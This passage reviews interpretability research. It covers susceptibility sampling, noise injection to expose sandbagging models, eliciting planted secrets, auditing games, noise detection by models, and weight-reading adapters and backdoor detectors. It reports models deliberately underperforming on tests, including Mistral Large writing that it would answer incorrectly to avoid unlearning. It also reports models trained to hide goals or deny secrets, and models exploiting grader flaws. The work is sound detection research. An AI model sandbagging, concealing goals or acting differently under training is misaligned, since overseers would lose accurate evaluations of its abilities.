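For text A, the two products of $\phi_C$ and Δ*L* are 0.02 and 0.18, which average 0.10. The product of the averages is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. The covariance is 0.10 − 0.08 = 0.02, and the minus sign in the formula makes the susceptibility −0.02.

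A negative value means that changes to the head that harm the model in general harm its predictions of this text even more. Baker and colleagues take this as a sign that the head helps to predict the text, which they call expression, and a positive value as a sign that it works against the prediction, which they call suppression. But the formula compares each text with the average, so a head could also get a positive value for text it helps to predict, if it helps more with other text.

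Real networks have far too many possible neighbours to list, so a program samples them. The usual method, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), starts at the trained weights $w^*$ and takes many small steps:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\Big[n\beta\,\nabla L(w_t) + \gamma\,(w_t - w^*)\Big] + \sqrt{\varepsilon}\;\xi_t$$

The first term in the brackets pushes the weights towards a lower loss, and the second pulls them back towards their trained values with strength *γ*. The last term adds random numbers, *ξ*, so that the weights keep moving, and *ε* sets the size of the steps. The program records the losses along the way and calculates the covariance from them. Each component needs a separate run in which only its weights move.

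### Telling attention heads apart

The "new text" can be as small as one token in one context. Baker and colleagues calculated susceptibilities for thousands of such tokens in a transformer with 3 million weights, two layers of eight attention heads and no feed-forward layers. This gave each token 16 susceptibilities, one for each head. They looked for patterns using principal component analysis, which finds the combination of heads along which the tokens differ most, then the next such combination, and so on.

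The first combination accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. It was nearly the same for every head, and mainly distinguished the ends of words from their beginnings. The second accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it sorted the heads into two groups. One group was the heads that earlier researchers had identified as the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. For example, after "the cat" has appeared once, the circuit makes "cat" more likely the next time "the" appears. The other group contained all the remaining heads. Most of those in the second layer predict common short phrases. A third combination partly matched heads known to help close brackets.

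The second result is good evidence that susceptibilities reflect what heads do, even though it involves only a small share of the variation. If a coin toss assigned each head to a group, the split would match the known one in both layers about once in 16,000 tries. The team also trained three more copies of the model from different random starts, and the induction circuit stood out in the same way in all three.

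Baker and colleagues also compared susceptibilities with ablation, using two heads and two kinds of text. For individual tokens, a head's susceptibility had almost no correlation with the change in loss when they zeroed that head. They take this to mean that susceptibilities provide new information. It also means that ablation can't confirm a head's susceptibility to a particular token, even though the grouping of heads agrees with roles that researchers had found partly by ablation.

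All these heads had known roles. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) looked for something new by mapping the susceptibilities of the same small model at several points in training. Tokens in repeated sequences gradually separated from the rest as the induction circuit formed. Spaces and line breaks also split off into a region that the team called the "spacing fin" and linked to counting spaces. Nobody had noticed this structure before, and someone had to examine the tokens in the region to guess its purpose.

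### Larger models

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context, using Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million weights. An algorithm then found 510 clusters of tokens with similar susceptibilities. The clusters often reflected a token's use rather than its spelling. Asterisks used for multiplication and asterisks used for italics were in different clusters, while "will", "must", "should" and "would" were in the same one.

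A language model wrote labels such as "months and seasons" after the clustering, and people reviewed them, so the labels themselves were not read out of the network. They describe which predictions the network's heads respond to in a similar way, but not how the network makes those predictions. About half the clusters (50.8%) matched features that a different method had found in the activations of a related model with 70 million weights, so the clusters are probably not just a product of the clustering program.

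The same clusters also held together, at least loosely, in models with up to 1.4 billion weights. But when Gordon and colleagues searched the larger models directly, they found only 241 to 358 clusters. Larger models have presumably learned more patterns, so the method seems to miss more of them as models grow. Cost is a lesser obstacle, since Baker and colleagues spent about $5,000 to calculate susceptibilities for every head of the model with 1.4 billion weights.

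*Structural Inference* calculated a component's response from the data. *Patterning* (2026) did the reverse, calculating what change to the training data should produce a desired response. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied this to a model with 9 billion weights that scored chatbot answers but gave too much credit for length and formatting. For each of 74,508 pairs of training answers, they estimated how giving the pair more weight would change the model's losses on a test. They then reweighted the pairs and retrained the model.

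Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% when the better answer was the plainer one, but fell from 87.6% to 73.6% when it was the longer or more elaborate one. The overall score hardly changed. The one severe side effect was on harmless questions that a chatbot should answer rather than refuse. The researchers traced most of this effect to a small class of training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal.

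So calculations about tiny changes can guide a large change, though the team tried several targets and strengths before settling on this combination. The experiment gives little evidence about where the model stores its bias, because the team measured how test scores responded, not how the model's components did.

### How small is small enough?

These methods assume that the sampled weights stay close to the trained ones. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) checked this in Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion weights. With standard settings, SGLD moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When the pull toward the trained weights was strong enough to prevent this, the samples reflected little except the pull. Studies that use these methods therefore need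 to check that the samples stay close, though this finding doesn't show that the results from the much smaller model are wrong.

The estimates also depended on how long the program ran and which steps were averaged. In 90.5% of the runs that Ji and colleagues examined for individual components, the loss was still rising during the steps that researchers would normally use. Averaging only those steps, rather than all steps, typically gave values nearly twice as large. The ranking of the components was almost the same either way, so comparisons between components are more reliable than the values themselves.

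Ji and colleagues then compared small changes with ablation. For each of the model's 144 attention heads and feed-forward layers, they estimated a quantity related to susceptibility, roughly the number of steep directions in the component's weights. This time they kept the samples within a region where the model's predictions stayed the same. On strings of nested brackets, ranking the components by this quantity gave fairly similar results to ranking them by the damage from zeroing them (a rank correlation of 0.64), but on ordinary text containing brackets, the correlation was only 0.16.

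Small changes also failed to show how much duplicate heads mattered together. The eight heads in the first layer could largely replace one another, so zeroing them all did far more damage than the sum of the damage from zeroing each alone. Over the course of training, the heads' total curvature correlated with that sum (0.71) but not with the damage from zeroing them all (0.03). A tiny change to one head leaves its duplicates in place, just as removing that head does.

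Even a single neuron can respond very differently to small and large changes. For example, the neuron with weights of 0.5 and −2 and a bias of 1 outputs zero for inputs of 3 and 2 because its total is −1.5. Changing any of these numbers by 0.1 leaves the total negative, so small perturbations in every direction have no effect on the output for that input. But changing the second weight from −2 to −1 raises the total to 0.5 and switches the neuron on. Averaging over many inputs helps because the neuron will be on for some of them, but the average can't show what a large change would do for this particular input.

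Some researchers instead perturb weights by large amounts to find out which parts of an input led to an answer. Lymperopoulos and Kanellopoulou (2026), in *From Weight Perturbation to Feature Attribution for Explaining Fully Connected Neural Networks*, propose resetting all the weights attached to one pixel to the values they had before training, then measuring how the output changes. In small networks that classified digits and clothing, this gave results competitive with established methods. The method produces a map of the pixels that mattered for one image, but a person still has to work out which features of those pixels the network responded to.

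## Can random noise make a model show abilities or secrets it hides?

Sometimes it can. If a prompt tells a language model to do badly on a test, adding random numbers to the model's weights often brings its score back up. The effect was much smaller in several models that researchers had trained to hide an ability or keep a secret.

In this kind of noise injection, the researcher adds increasing amounts of noise to the whole model until it can no longer write coherent text, and records its test scores along the way. The researcher doesn't need to know what the model has learned or where that knowledge is stored. Unlike the sampling used to estimate susceptibilities, this method doesn't pull the weights back towards their trained values.

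So far, researchers have mainly used random noise to look for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test of ability. AI companies and governments use such tests to judge how dangerous a model could be. A developer who wants to avoid restrictions might train a model to score low, or a model might sandbag without anyone intending it to.

The method assumes that hiding an ability is more fragile than the ability itself. To sandbag on a multiple-choice question, a model has to work out the right answer and then choose a different one. Noise might disrupt the second step and spare most of the first, since networks such as AlexNet can tolerate a lot of random damage. If so, a sandbagging model's score should rise at some level of noise, while the score of a model that isn't sandbagging should only fall. But training might make the hiding just as robust as the ability.

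### Five hundred noisy versions

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, tested this idea on models with up to about 120 billion weights. They added a separate random number, ε, to each weight *w*:

$$w' = w + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

The random numbers follow a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, centred on zero. Its width, σ, sets the strength of the noise, and about two-thirds of the numbers lie between −σ and σ. Tice and colleagues usually raised σ from 0 to 0.01 in 100 equal steps, and went through all the steps five times with new random numbers. This gave 500 noisy versions of a model, which all took the same test. The team summarised the results as an improvement ratio:

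$$\phi = \frac{m}{b}$$

Here *b* is the score of the undisturbed model and *m* is the best score of any noisy version. If the undisturbed model gets 30% of the questions right and the best noisy version gets 60%, the ratio is 2.

Some of the models sandbagged because of a prompt. For example, the team told one family of models that the future of humanity depended on their giving wrong answers. Other models were password-locked, meaning they had been trained to perform badly unless the prompt contained a set password. Adding the password shows such a model's full ability. The table shows selected results.

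| Model and test | Cause of the low score | Ratio when performing normally | Ratio when sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, school science | Prompt | 1.03 | 1.97 |
| Llama 3 8B, hazardous knowledge | Prompt | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Phi-3 small, hazardous knowledge | Prompt | 1.03 | 1.20 |
| Phi-3 medium, school science | Prompt | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, school science | Prompt | 1.00 | 2.74 |
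| DeepSeek Math 7B, word problems | Password lock | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral 7B, hazardous knowledge | Password lock | 1.01 | 3.12 |

The ratio was reliably higher for the sandbagging version in every case that Tice and colleagues repeated. A simple program given only the ratio could tell sandbagging from normal performance about 96% of the time, even for a model left out of its training data. The length of the prompt did not explain the effect. The team also tested a short prompt in which they varied only one number, the maximum percentage of questions that Llama 3 8B should get right. Noise still helped whenever that number was below the model's normal score.

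The ratio of 10.29 is less impressive than it looks, because it is possible only if the undisturbed model got fewer than 10% of the questions right. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so noise that wiped out the instruction and left the model guessing would more than double its score. A score so far below chance would also be suspicious without any noise, since a model has to recognize the right answer to avoid it that consistently.

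### How much of the gain could be luck?

Taking the best of 500 scores raises the ratio even if the noise does nothing useful. Suppose a test has 100 questions (these numbers are illustrative and not from the paper). A model with a 25% chance of getting each question right scores about 25 on average, but if it takes the test 500 times, with independent luck each time, its best score will be about 38. The ratio is then about 1.5, even though the model has no hidden ability. A model with an 80% chance on each question would have a best score of about 92 and a ratio of only 1.15, because a dozen extra points are a smaller proportion of a high starting score.

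The problem is even worse with very low scores. A model with a 2% chance on each question would probably get about seven right in its luckiest run, which is a ratio of 3.5. So a ratio is hard to judge without the two scores used to calculate it.

Luck adds less than this in practice, because the noisy versions are not independent. A version with very little noise gives almost the same answers as the original. The models in the table had ratios of only 1.00 to 1.07 when they performed normally, below the 1.15 in the illustration. But Tice and colleagues compared each sandbagging model with the same model at its best, not with a model that really is as weak as the sandbagging one appears. The ratios of about 1.2 on the test of hazardous knowledge could therefore be mostly luck, even though they are reliably higher than the normal model's.

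The team also tried up to 100 sets of random numbers at one noise strength. The best score rose as they added sets, then levelled off near the model's normal score. Some of this rise would be expected by chance.

### A model that nobody told to underperform

The most realistic test involved Mistral Large, the biggest of the models. The prompt asked the model to do its best on school mathematics, but also included a note about the developers' plan to withhold the model and remove its knowledge of arithmetic if it scored above 5%. Without noise, the model got 66.6% of 30 problems right. Two of the noisy versions got all 30 right.

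That is unlikely to be luck, because a model with a two-thirds chance on each problem would get all 30 right only about five times in a million attempts. But this is one model in one situation, and Tice and colleagues could not do enough runs to estimate the uncertainty. The result was also sensitive to the prompt's wording. When they removed the prompt's phrase about someone monitoring the answers, the model went back to full performance without any noise.

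It is not clear what the noise disrupted. In one wrong answer, the undisturbed model discussed the threshold and wrote, "I will provide an incorrect answer to stay within the safe range." The two perfect versions did not mention the note. The noise may have stopped the model from considering the note at all, so that it never formed a plan to hide anything. Anyone who read the undisturbed model's reasoning could also have learned that it was sandbagging, and why, without adding noise.

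*Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities* reports an independent replication that tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, on 350 word problems. The experimenter prompted the model to be much worse at mathematics than normal, then tried 10 sets of random numbers as noise, each at five strengths. Some sets raised the score and others did not. In some cases, the same set lowered the score at a low strength and raised it at a higher one.

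The model usually sandbagged by skipping the step-by-step working and guessing. Noisy versions that skipped the working more often scored lower, so the noise seems to have helped mainly by making the model write out its working again.

The improvement ratio alone could not have shown this. It would be the same whether the noise had undone an instruction, a habit from training or a preference for short answers, and the experimenter had to read the answers to find out. The ratio does not show which weights were responsible either, since the noise changed all of them. In the terms of eliciting, localising and reading out, noise only elicits. (Some researchers have instead trained language models to read weights and describe what they hold.)

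### Mathematics and hidden goals

Researchers have also added noise to activations instead of weights. The results have been weaker, especially for answers that take many steps.

A researcher added random vectors to the activations of a model that was password-locked on mathematics while it worked through 32 problems. The noise did not help when the model always chose its most likely next token, but the best of 100 vectors helped a little when the model sampled tokens according to their probabilities. The researcher then used noise while collecting the model's best attempts as training examples, but this never really helped the model learn to show its ability. Noise had a much larger effect in a simpler case, where the prompt told another model to answer like a toddler who can't count well and the model had to answer immediately.

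A long solution gives noise more chances to cause an error. If noise leaves each step right 90% of the time, a ten-step solution will be fully correct only about 35% of the time. Tice and colleagues likewise expect their method to work less well on harder tests, where noise may disrupt the ability as easily as it disrupts the hiding. But the length of the solution can't be the whole explanation, because noise in the weights did improve performance on the word problems in their tests, which also take several steps.

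Activation noise also had little effect on a model that an auditing team had trained to pursue a hidden goal. When asked questions such as what would explain its odd behaviour, the model revealed the goal in roughly 0.1–0.2% of its answers without noise, and in about 0.7% with the best strength of noise that the team tried.

One of the researchers gave two reasons not to conclude too much from this. First, the team had trained the model to resist attempts to extract its goal, which may have made resisting something like a reflex. Drunk people keep their reflexes but struggle to plan, and noise might likewise spare a reflex but disrupt a deception the model has to reason out each time. Second, the team had tried only one kind of noise, the same random vector added at every token in the middle layers.

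### Three kinds of secret

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) compares noise with other ways of uncovering a secret. The researchers fine-tuned three kinds of model to use a piece of knowledge but refuse to reveal it.

- One model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says the word.
- Another follows an instruction that appears in the prompt in Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The model never reveals what the instruction says.
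- The last answers every question as if the user were a woman (or, in another version, a man), but denies knowing the user's gender.

The team then asked each model directly for its secret. A smaller language model, the auditor, guessed the secret from the response and the output of one method for uncovering secrets. The team told the auditor what kind of secret to look for. The table shows the percentage of correct guesses for the word and the gender. For the instruction, it shows how closely the best of five guesses matched the real instruction, on a scale from 0 to 100.

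| What the auditor received | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the ordinary response | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| A response under activation noise | 1.4 | 16.8 | 57.1 |
| A response with more random word choice | 1.6 | 23.0 | 59.8 |
| The best method of reading the activations | 4.1 | 52.2 | 87.0 |
| A response that the researchers had started | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |

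Activation noise barely helped. Random guessing would get the gender right half the time, so 57.1% is a small gain. Cywiński and colleagues explain that noise made the text less coherent, and that this text sometimes contained a clue, such as an emoji associated with one gender. Sometimes a noisy model also gave more hints instead of answering the question. Sampling words more randomly did slightly better than noise in all three cases, without changing the model's internal workings.

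The most effective methods were much simpler. In one, the researchers wrote the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish the sentence. Getting the model to write the user's side of the conversation worked slightly better. Both methods largely failed to reveal the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that English word, but they worked better when the researchers asked for it in another language.

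Unlike a higher test score, a completed sentence can state the secret in words. But the auditor still had to trust it, and the researchers could check the guesses only because they had planted the secrets. Cywiński and colleagues add that each secret came from a single round of fine-tuning. Secrets that emerge over longer, more varied training might be more widely spread through the model and harder to extract. The researchers also gave the auditor only one response at a time, and a longer conversation might have uncovered some of the secrets without any special method.

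### An auditing game

Success is easier to judge in a test for hidden ability, because entering a password-locked model's password shows how much it is hiding. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest led by the UK AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models, two of them password-locked, and gave some models distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to find the sandbagging models without knowing how the first team had trained them. It classified only one of the five correctly, and two once it could also fine-tune the models.

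One of the two sandbagging models, Cedar, imitated a much smaller model on a wide range of tests unless the prompt contained its password. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking challenges, and its "password" was an unusual indentation in its list of tools.

Taylor and colleagues tried adding noise to the weights only after the contest, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. For models that sandbagged because of a prompt, the improvement ratio was typically about 2, in line with the earlier results. For Cedar and Oak, the ratio averaged 1.094 on the tasks where they sandbagged and 1.038 on tasks where they performed well. The difference is statistically significant but too small and inconsistent to be a reliable sign of sandbagging. Part of it may be due to luck, which adds more to low scores.

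These averages slightly understate the noise's effect, because the models sandbagged only mildly. The password raised Cedar's score on a set of reasoning puzzles from 75% to 90%, so complete recovery would give a ratio of only 1.2. Noise gave a ratio of at most about 1.25 on both the puzzles and a set of difficult science questions. But noise often raised scores even when the password was present, so its effect was not limited to undoing the sandbagging.

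Fine-tuning was far more effective. Taylor and colleagues trained each model repeatedly on a single correct solution written by a stronger model, and kept the version that scored highest. The table compares the two sandbagging models with Baobab, which was not sandbagging.

| Model and test | Before training | With the password | After training on one solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, reasoning puzzles | 75% | 90% | 92% |
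| Cedar, science questions | 37% | 45% | 54% |
| Oak, hacking challenges | 28% | 41% | 64% |
| Baobab, science questions | 55% | – | 65% |
| Baobab, tic-tac-toe | 28% | – | 98% |

Training on one solution took Cedar and Oak above the scores they reached with their passwords, so it must have done more than remove the sandbagging. It also improved Baobab. The gain at tic-tac-toe was huge because the computer opponent always played the same way, so Baobab could win by copying the moves in the solution. A large gain from fine-tuning therefore doesn't prove sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues suggest that sandbagging may be easier to train away than to detect.

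They are cautious about extending this to real cases. Cedar and Oak had learned to underperform directly, without reasoning about when to do it. A model that sandbags in pursuit of a goal might resist, for example by performing well on anything that looks like training and underperforming elsewhere. Oak already showed a mild version of this problem, since training it on other kinds of task barely improved its hacking score. An auditor would therefore need to know which kind of task to train on. Both sandbagging models also came from the same original model, and all the tests had clear right answers.

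Anyone who can add noise to a model's weights can usually fine-tune the model instead. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) acknowledges that its own methods, which change a model's activations, also need access to the weights, and that ordinary fine-tuning on examples already brings out a hidden ability when that access is available.

Noise has the advantage of needing no correct solutions to train on, and Tice and colleagues recommend it when good examples are not available. But somebody must still be able to mark the answers to tell which of the 500 noisy versions did best. Noise is therefore useful in a fairly narrow range of cases, where people can recognise a good answer but can't produce one.

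### Can a model notice the noise?

A model that sandbags on purpose might take noise as a sign that someone is testing it. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues found in 2026 that models can at least detect such a disturbance (*Language Models Recognize Dropout and Gaussian Noise Applied to Their Activations*). They gave four models, with 8 to 32 billion weights, a prompt containing two sentences. They disturbed the activations for one sentence, either by adding Gaussian noise or by setting random activations to zero, as in dropout, and then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed.

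When the disturbance was strong enough, all four models correctly identified the disturbed sentence about 80% of the time or more, and the two Qwen models always did. Over a range of strengths, the models could find the disturbance and still answer more than 95% of easy questions about the sentences' topics correctly, so they were not simply choosing the disturbed sentence whatever the question.

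Naming the type of disturbance was much harder. Only Qwen3-32B showed signs of doing this without examples, and its success depended on how the options were worded. It chose "jitter" over "masking" for 89.6% of the sentences with the strongest noise. When the options were "dropout" and "noise", it almost always chose "dropout", and chose "noise" for only 15.5% of those sentences.

Fornasiere and colleagues worry mainly about training. Developers sometimes use dropout in training, so a model that recognised it could learn to behave differently in training than in use. The researchers expect that developers could easily remove this particular signal. They did not test whether any model changes its behaviour when it detects a disturbance, or whether a model can detect noise in its weights. Detecting noise in the weights may well be harder, because their models could compare the disturbed sentence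 with an undisturbed one, whereas noise in the weights affects every sentence in the prompt.

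## Can a language model be trained to read weights and describe what they hold?

Researchers have trained language models to describe what weights hold, but only for recent, deliberate changes to a model's weights and for networks with a few thousand weights. Nobody has done it for everything a full-sized language model learned in training. A person has to interpret the results of ablation, noise and the other perturbations, whereas a language model trained to read weights would write the description itself.

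Most of this work concerns weight updates, which are the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. Updates are a convenient place to start because the researchers choose what to teach the model, so they know the right description in advance.

### A model that describes its own update

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, introduced a method they call diff interpretation tuning. It begins with a model *M* and many fine-tuned versions of it, each with its own update $\delta_i$. The researchers then train a single adapter *A*, a small LoRA addition to the weight matrices, to minimise

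$$L(A) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p\big(y_i \mid q;\; M + \delta_i + A\big)$$

Here *q* is a question, such as "What topic were you trained on?", and $y_i$ is the right answer for version *i*. Training changes only the adapter. Because the question and the adapter are the same for every version, any difference between the answers must come from the updates.

For the main test, the team made 4,760 updates to a model, each with a hidden topic, such as the NBA basketball league. They trained each updated model to bring up its topic only if the user's message began with a code whose first three digits were right, and to behave like the original model otherwise. When asked whether language models are smart, the NBA version compared them to star players if those digits were right and answered normally if they weren't.

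The adapter was trained on 4,660 of the updates and tested on the other 100. A language model scored each guess from 1 (hardly related) to 5 (nearly identical). For example, "Artistic Expression" scored 4 when the topic was art exhibitions, and "Looping" scored 2 when the topic was the Möbius strip.

| How the guess was made | Average score, Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model for its topic | 1.21 | 1.12 |
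| Guessing from its answers to 20 ordinary questions | 1.38 | 1.55 |
| Asking for the topic, with the code | 3.28 | 4.09 |
| 20 ordinary questions, with the code | 4.73 | 4.62 |
| Asking for the topic, with the adapter and no code | 4.76 | 4.82 |

The adapter did about as well as someone who already had the code. An AI agent that could send 20 messages to both the fine-tuned model and the original did worse than asking the 20 ordinary questions, and on Qwen3-4B even 100 messages did not help much. The adapter also worked on a new kind of trigger, an invisible character in the message. It was less reliable when fine-tuning had changed all the weights freely instead of through a small addition, and its score fell to 2.75 for Qwen3-4B but only to 4.58 for Gemma3-4B.

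The method needs many examples. The average score on Qwen3-4B rose from 2.32 with 36 training updates to 4.49 with 582. But each update for that model cost less than two cents to make.

In a second test, the team fine-tuned models on 100 short news stories that all expanded on one headline without stating it. The adapter had to produce the headline, and scored 4.22 and 4.56 on the same two models. This result is less impressive, because asking the model for a news story and having another model summarise it scored 3.65 and 4.11.

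An adapter trained for one of these tests was nearly useless on the other, with scores between 1.08 and 1.25. When Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to name the three-digit code instead of the topic, it got none of the 100 right in any of five models. They suggest that finding the code may be a harder problem, and compare it to a program that scrambles its input and prints "yes" if the result matches a stored value. Anyone who reads the program can see that it sometimes prints "yes", but finding an input that makes it do so is very hard.

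### Larger models and hidden behaviours

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, applied the same idea to Llama 3.3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights. They trained the adapter on several hundred versions of the model with a much wider range of planted behaviours, such as always choosing the cheapest house or playing down fire risks. They then added a second stage of training to discourage invented answers. A language model scored the adapter's reports against the truth, and the training made accurate reports more likely than inaccurate ones.

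This adapter worked, to some extent, on models that other researchers had trained in different ways. One test used 56 models with hidden behaviours that their makers had trained them not to admit. An AI agent using the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool. The agent had 10 guesses per model, so 59% is less impressive than it sounds. The adapter helped more with another model, which its makers had trained to exploit flaws in the program that graded its answers. With the adapter, that model revealed 16 of its 52 related habits, compared with two without it, but it never mentioned the aim behind them.

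Shenoy and colleagues also tested the adapter on Cedar and Oak, the sandbagging models that had barely responded to noise. The adapter claimed some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of its answers about them, compared with 15.8% for similar models that were not sandbagging. This difference is a useful warning sign, but the adapter usually got the details wrong. It typically reported that the model would answer questions on current events incorrectly without a password, which is closer to the adapter's training examples than to the behavior of Cedar or Oak. The team cautions that the two models may share some incidental feature with those examples.

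Larger models were better at describing themselves. On new behaviours of familiar kinds, accuracy rose from 37.7% in a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% in one with 14 billion.

### A reader for frozen updates

Chen, Lin and Shao (2026), in *Imprint Reader*, trained a complete copy of the language model Qwen3-14B to describe updates to the original. They call this copy the Reader. To make an update, they taught the original model one fact or one behaviour using eight questions and answers. They then trained the Reader's weights, $\theta_R$, to maximise

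$$\mathbb{E}_{k,\,m}\big[\log p(k \mid m;\; \theta_R + \Delta\theta_k)\big]$$

Here *k* is a sentence stating the fact or behaviour, $\Delta\theta_k$ is the update that came from teaching it, and *m* is the question. The program adds the update to the Reader and works out how to change the Reader's weights so that *k* becomes more probable. It then removes the update and makes the change. The update stays frozen throughout.

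The program picks the question at random from a pool of 224, regardless of the update. The question may ask for a summary of what the model has just learned, but it doesn't hint at the subject. Chen and colleagues also left out any fact that the model could already supply before the update or still could not supply after it.

Each batch of 64 training examples contained 24 updates that held facts, 24 that held behaviours, and 16 controls. Eight of the controls were all zeros and eight were random numbers. The right answer for all 16 was that there was nothing new to report, which was meant to discourage the model from making things up.

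The test used 100 new facts and 100 new behaviours, with 100 attempts at each. Another language model counted an attempt as correct only if it conveyed the complete statement, including the subject and any necessary details. At least one of the 100 attempts was correct for 2% of the facts and 16% of the behaviours. Someone who didn't already know the answer would also have to pick a correct attempt out of the hundred.

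These results are lower than the hidden-topic scores partly because the test was harder. Naming a topic takes a word or two, and near misses earned some credit. The Reader had to state facts, many of them from difficult science and mathematics problems, and a partly correct statement counted as a failure.

A more sensitive measurement shows that the Reader does get some information from the update. Chen and colleagues calculated the probability the Reader assigned to the correct description when given the right update, a wrong one (for some other fact or behaviour), or none. Compared with no update, the right one made each token of the description about 25% more probable on average, and the wrong one about 10%. The right update's advantage over the wrong one was therefore only about 13% per token, but over a sentence of 20 tokens this makes the correct description about 12 times as probable.

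The team found that they could also use this signal to edit the original model, Qwen3-14B. They wrote a description of the change they wanted, such as "The update taught me to refuse unsafe or dangerous requests", and calculated the gradient, which shows how changing each of the Reader's weights would affect the probability of that description. They could apply the gradient to Qwen3-14B because the Reader began as a copy of it, so every weight in the Reader has a counterpart in the original.

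In one experiment, the gradient helped choose 0.5% of the rows in the model's weight matrices to set to zero. The share of harmful requests that the model refused rose from 57.9% to 64.1%. With a description of becoming less likely to refuse, the share fell to 55.4%. Gradients from an untrained copy of the model did not produce this contrast, so the Reader's training evidently mattered. In another experiment, small changes to 0.1% of the rows raised a score for using software tools from 41.69% to 44.60%. A vague description of getting better at using tools raised it to 43.68%, so about two-thirds of the gain did not depend on naming particular skills.

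These edits are useful for control, but they do the reverse of a read-out. A person supplies the description and uses the gradient to find weights that match it.

### Weights as input

In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) give a network's weights to a language model with 3 billion weights of its own, much as they would give it words, and never run the network itself. Each row of a weight matrix becomes one vector, the same length as the language model's token vectors, plus a label for the matrix it came from.

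The target networks are tiny transformers that sort sequences of four tokens into 10 classes. Each has one layer, 16 feed-forward neurons and about 2,000 weights, not counting its token vectors. Training used new networks throughout, so the language model could not succeed by memorising a few of them.

The first task was to predict a target's output from its weights and an input. The language model learned the basic step, multiplying a matrix by a vector. As in grokking, its accuracy stayed near 10% for about 2,000 training steps and then jumped to about 92%. But when it had to reproduce a whole feed-forward block at once, its accuracy plateaued at 45%.

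The cause was the residual stream, where a block only adds to its input, *h*:

$$h_{\text{out}} = h + \mathrm{MLP}(h)$$

The block's weights affect only the second term, and *h* was part of the language model's input. Kabra and colleagues found that a classifier could score 45.1% using *h* alone. The language model had also relied on *h* and had never learned to process the matrices.

They solved this by having the language model carry out five multiplications, one at a time, while ordinary code handled the steps in between, such as non-linearities and additions. Accuracy on new targets rose to 99.0%. This shows that a language model can extract precise numbers from weights it receives as input. However, the method explains nothing about the target, and a few lines of code could do the multiplications exactly.

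The second task was to detect backdoors, which are planted behaviours where a trigger makes the network give an answer an attacker chose. The team trained a language model to answer 17 fixed questions about a network's weights, such as whether it has dead neurons, with short answers from a set list. None of the roughly 4,400 training networks had a backdoor. They were either normal or had harmless defects, though one of the defects was fairly similar to a backdoor because it made a particular token favour a particular class.

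The team then tested the language model on 50 clean networks and 50 with backdoors, and combined its answers to 13 of the questions into a suspicion score for each network. They report the results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen network with a backdoor scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The AUROC was 0.93 for backdoors with the trigger at the start of the sequence and 0.81 for a mixture of four kinds. The table breaks down the mixed test and compares the language model with a hand-made formula that measures the strength of one pathway through the attention layer.

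| Kind of backdoor | Language model | Hand-made formula |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger at the start | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Trigger at the start, trained to look normal to such formulas | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Trigger at the start, much weaker | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Trigger at the end | 0.74 | 0.52 |

The formula did slightly better than the language model on the kind of backdoor it suited, but no better than guessing on two other kinds. The language model did better than guessing on every kind tested, which matters if nobody knows what kind of attack to expect.

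False alarms are still a serious problem. At a setting that catches 94% of the backdoors whose trigger is at the start, the method also flags 20% of clean networks. If one network in 100 had such a backdoor, an auditor who checked 10,000 networks would get 94 correct alarms and 1,980 false ones.

Learning to simulate networks did not improve backdoor detection overall. When Kabra and colleagues trained the detector starting from the model that had learned to simulate networks, the AUROC on the mixed test fell from 0.81 to 0.73. The detector seems to rely on broad statistics of the weights, and answers such as "large" or "yes" do not name the trigger or its effect. The method would also be hard to scale because the number of input vectors grows with the size of the target network. The team expects the simple approach to become impractical beyond a few million weights.

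### Decoding or leaking?

| Method | What it reads | Where the weights go | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diff interpretation tuning | A weight update | Into the model that answers | Free text |
| Imprint Reader | A weight update | Into the model that answers | Free text |
| Weight Oracles | A tiny network's weights | Into the input, as data | Words from a fixed list |

The first two methods are similar. Goel and colleagues point out that adding an adapter to a fine-tuned model gives the same weights as adding the update to a model that already has the adapter. Either way, the update is active while the model answers. The model might be decoding the update, or the update might be influencing its answers directly, as fine-tuning normally does. In the second case, the extra training would only make the model more likely to disclose what it learned.

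There is good evidence that models reveal some of what they have learned. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to make risky economic choices, using examples that never described the choices as risky. The models could then describe their own behaviour, though they had not been trained to read weights.

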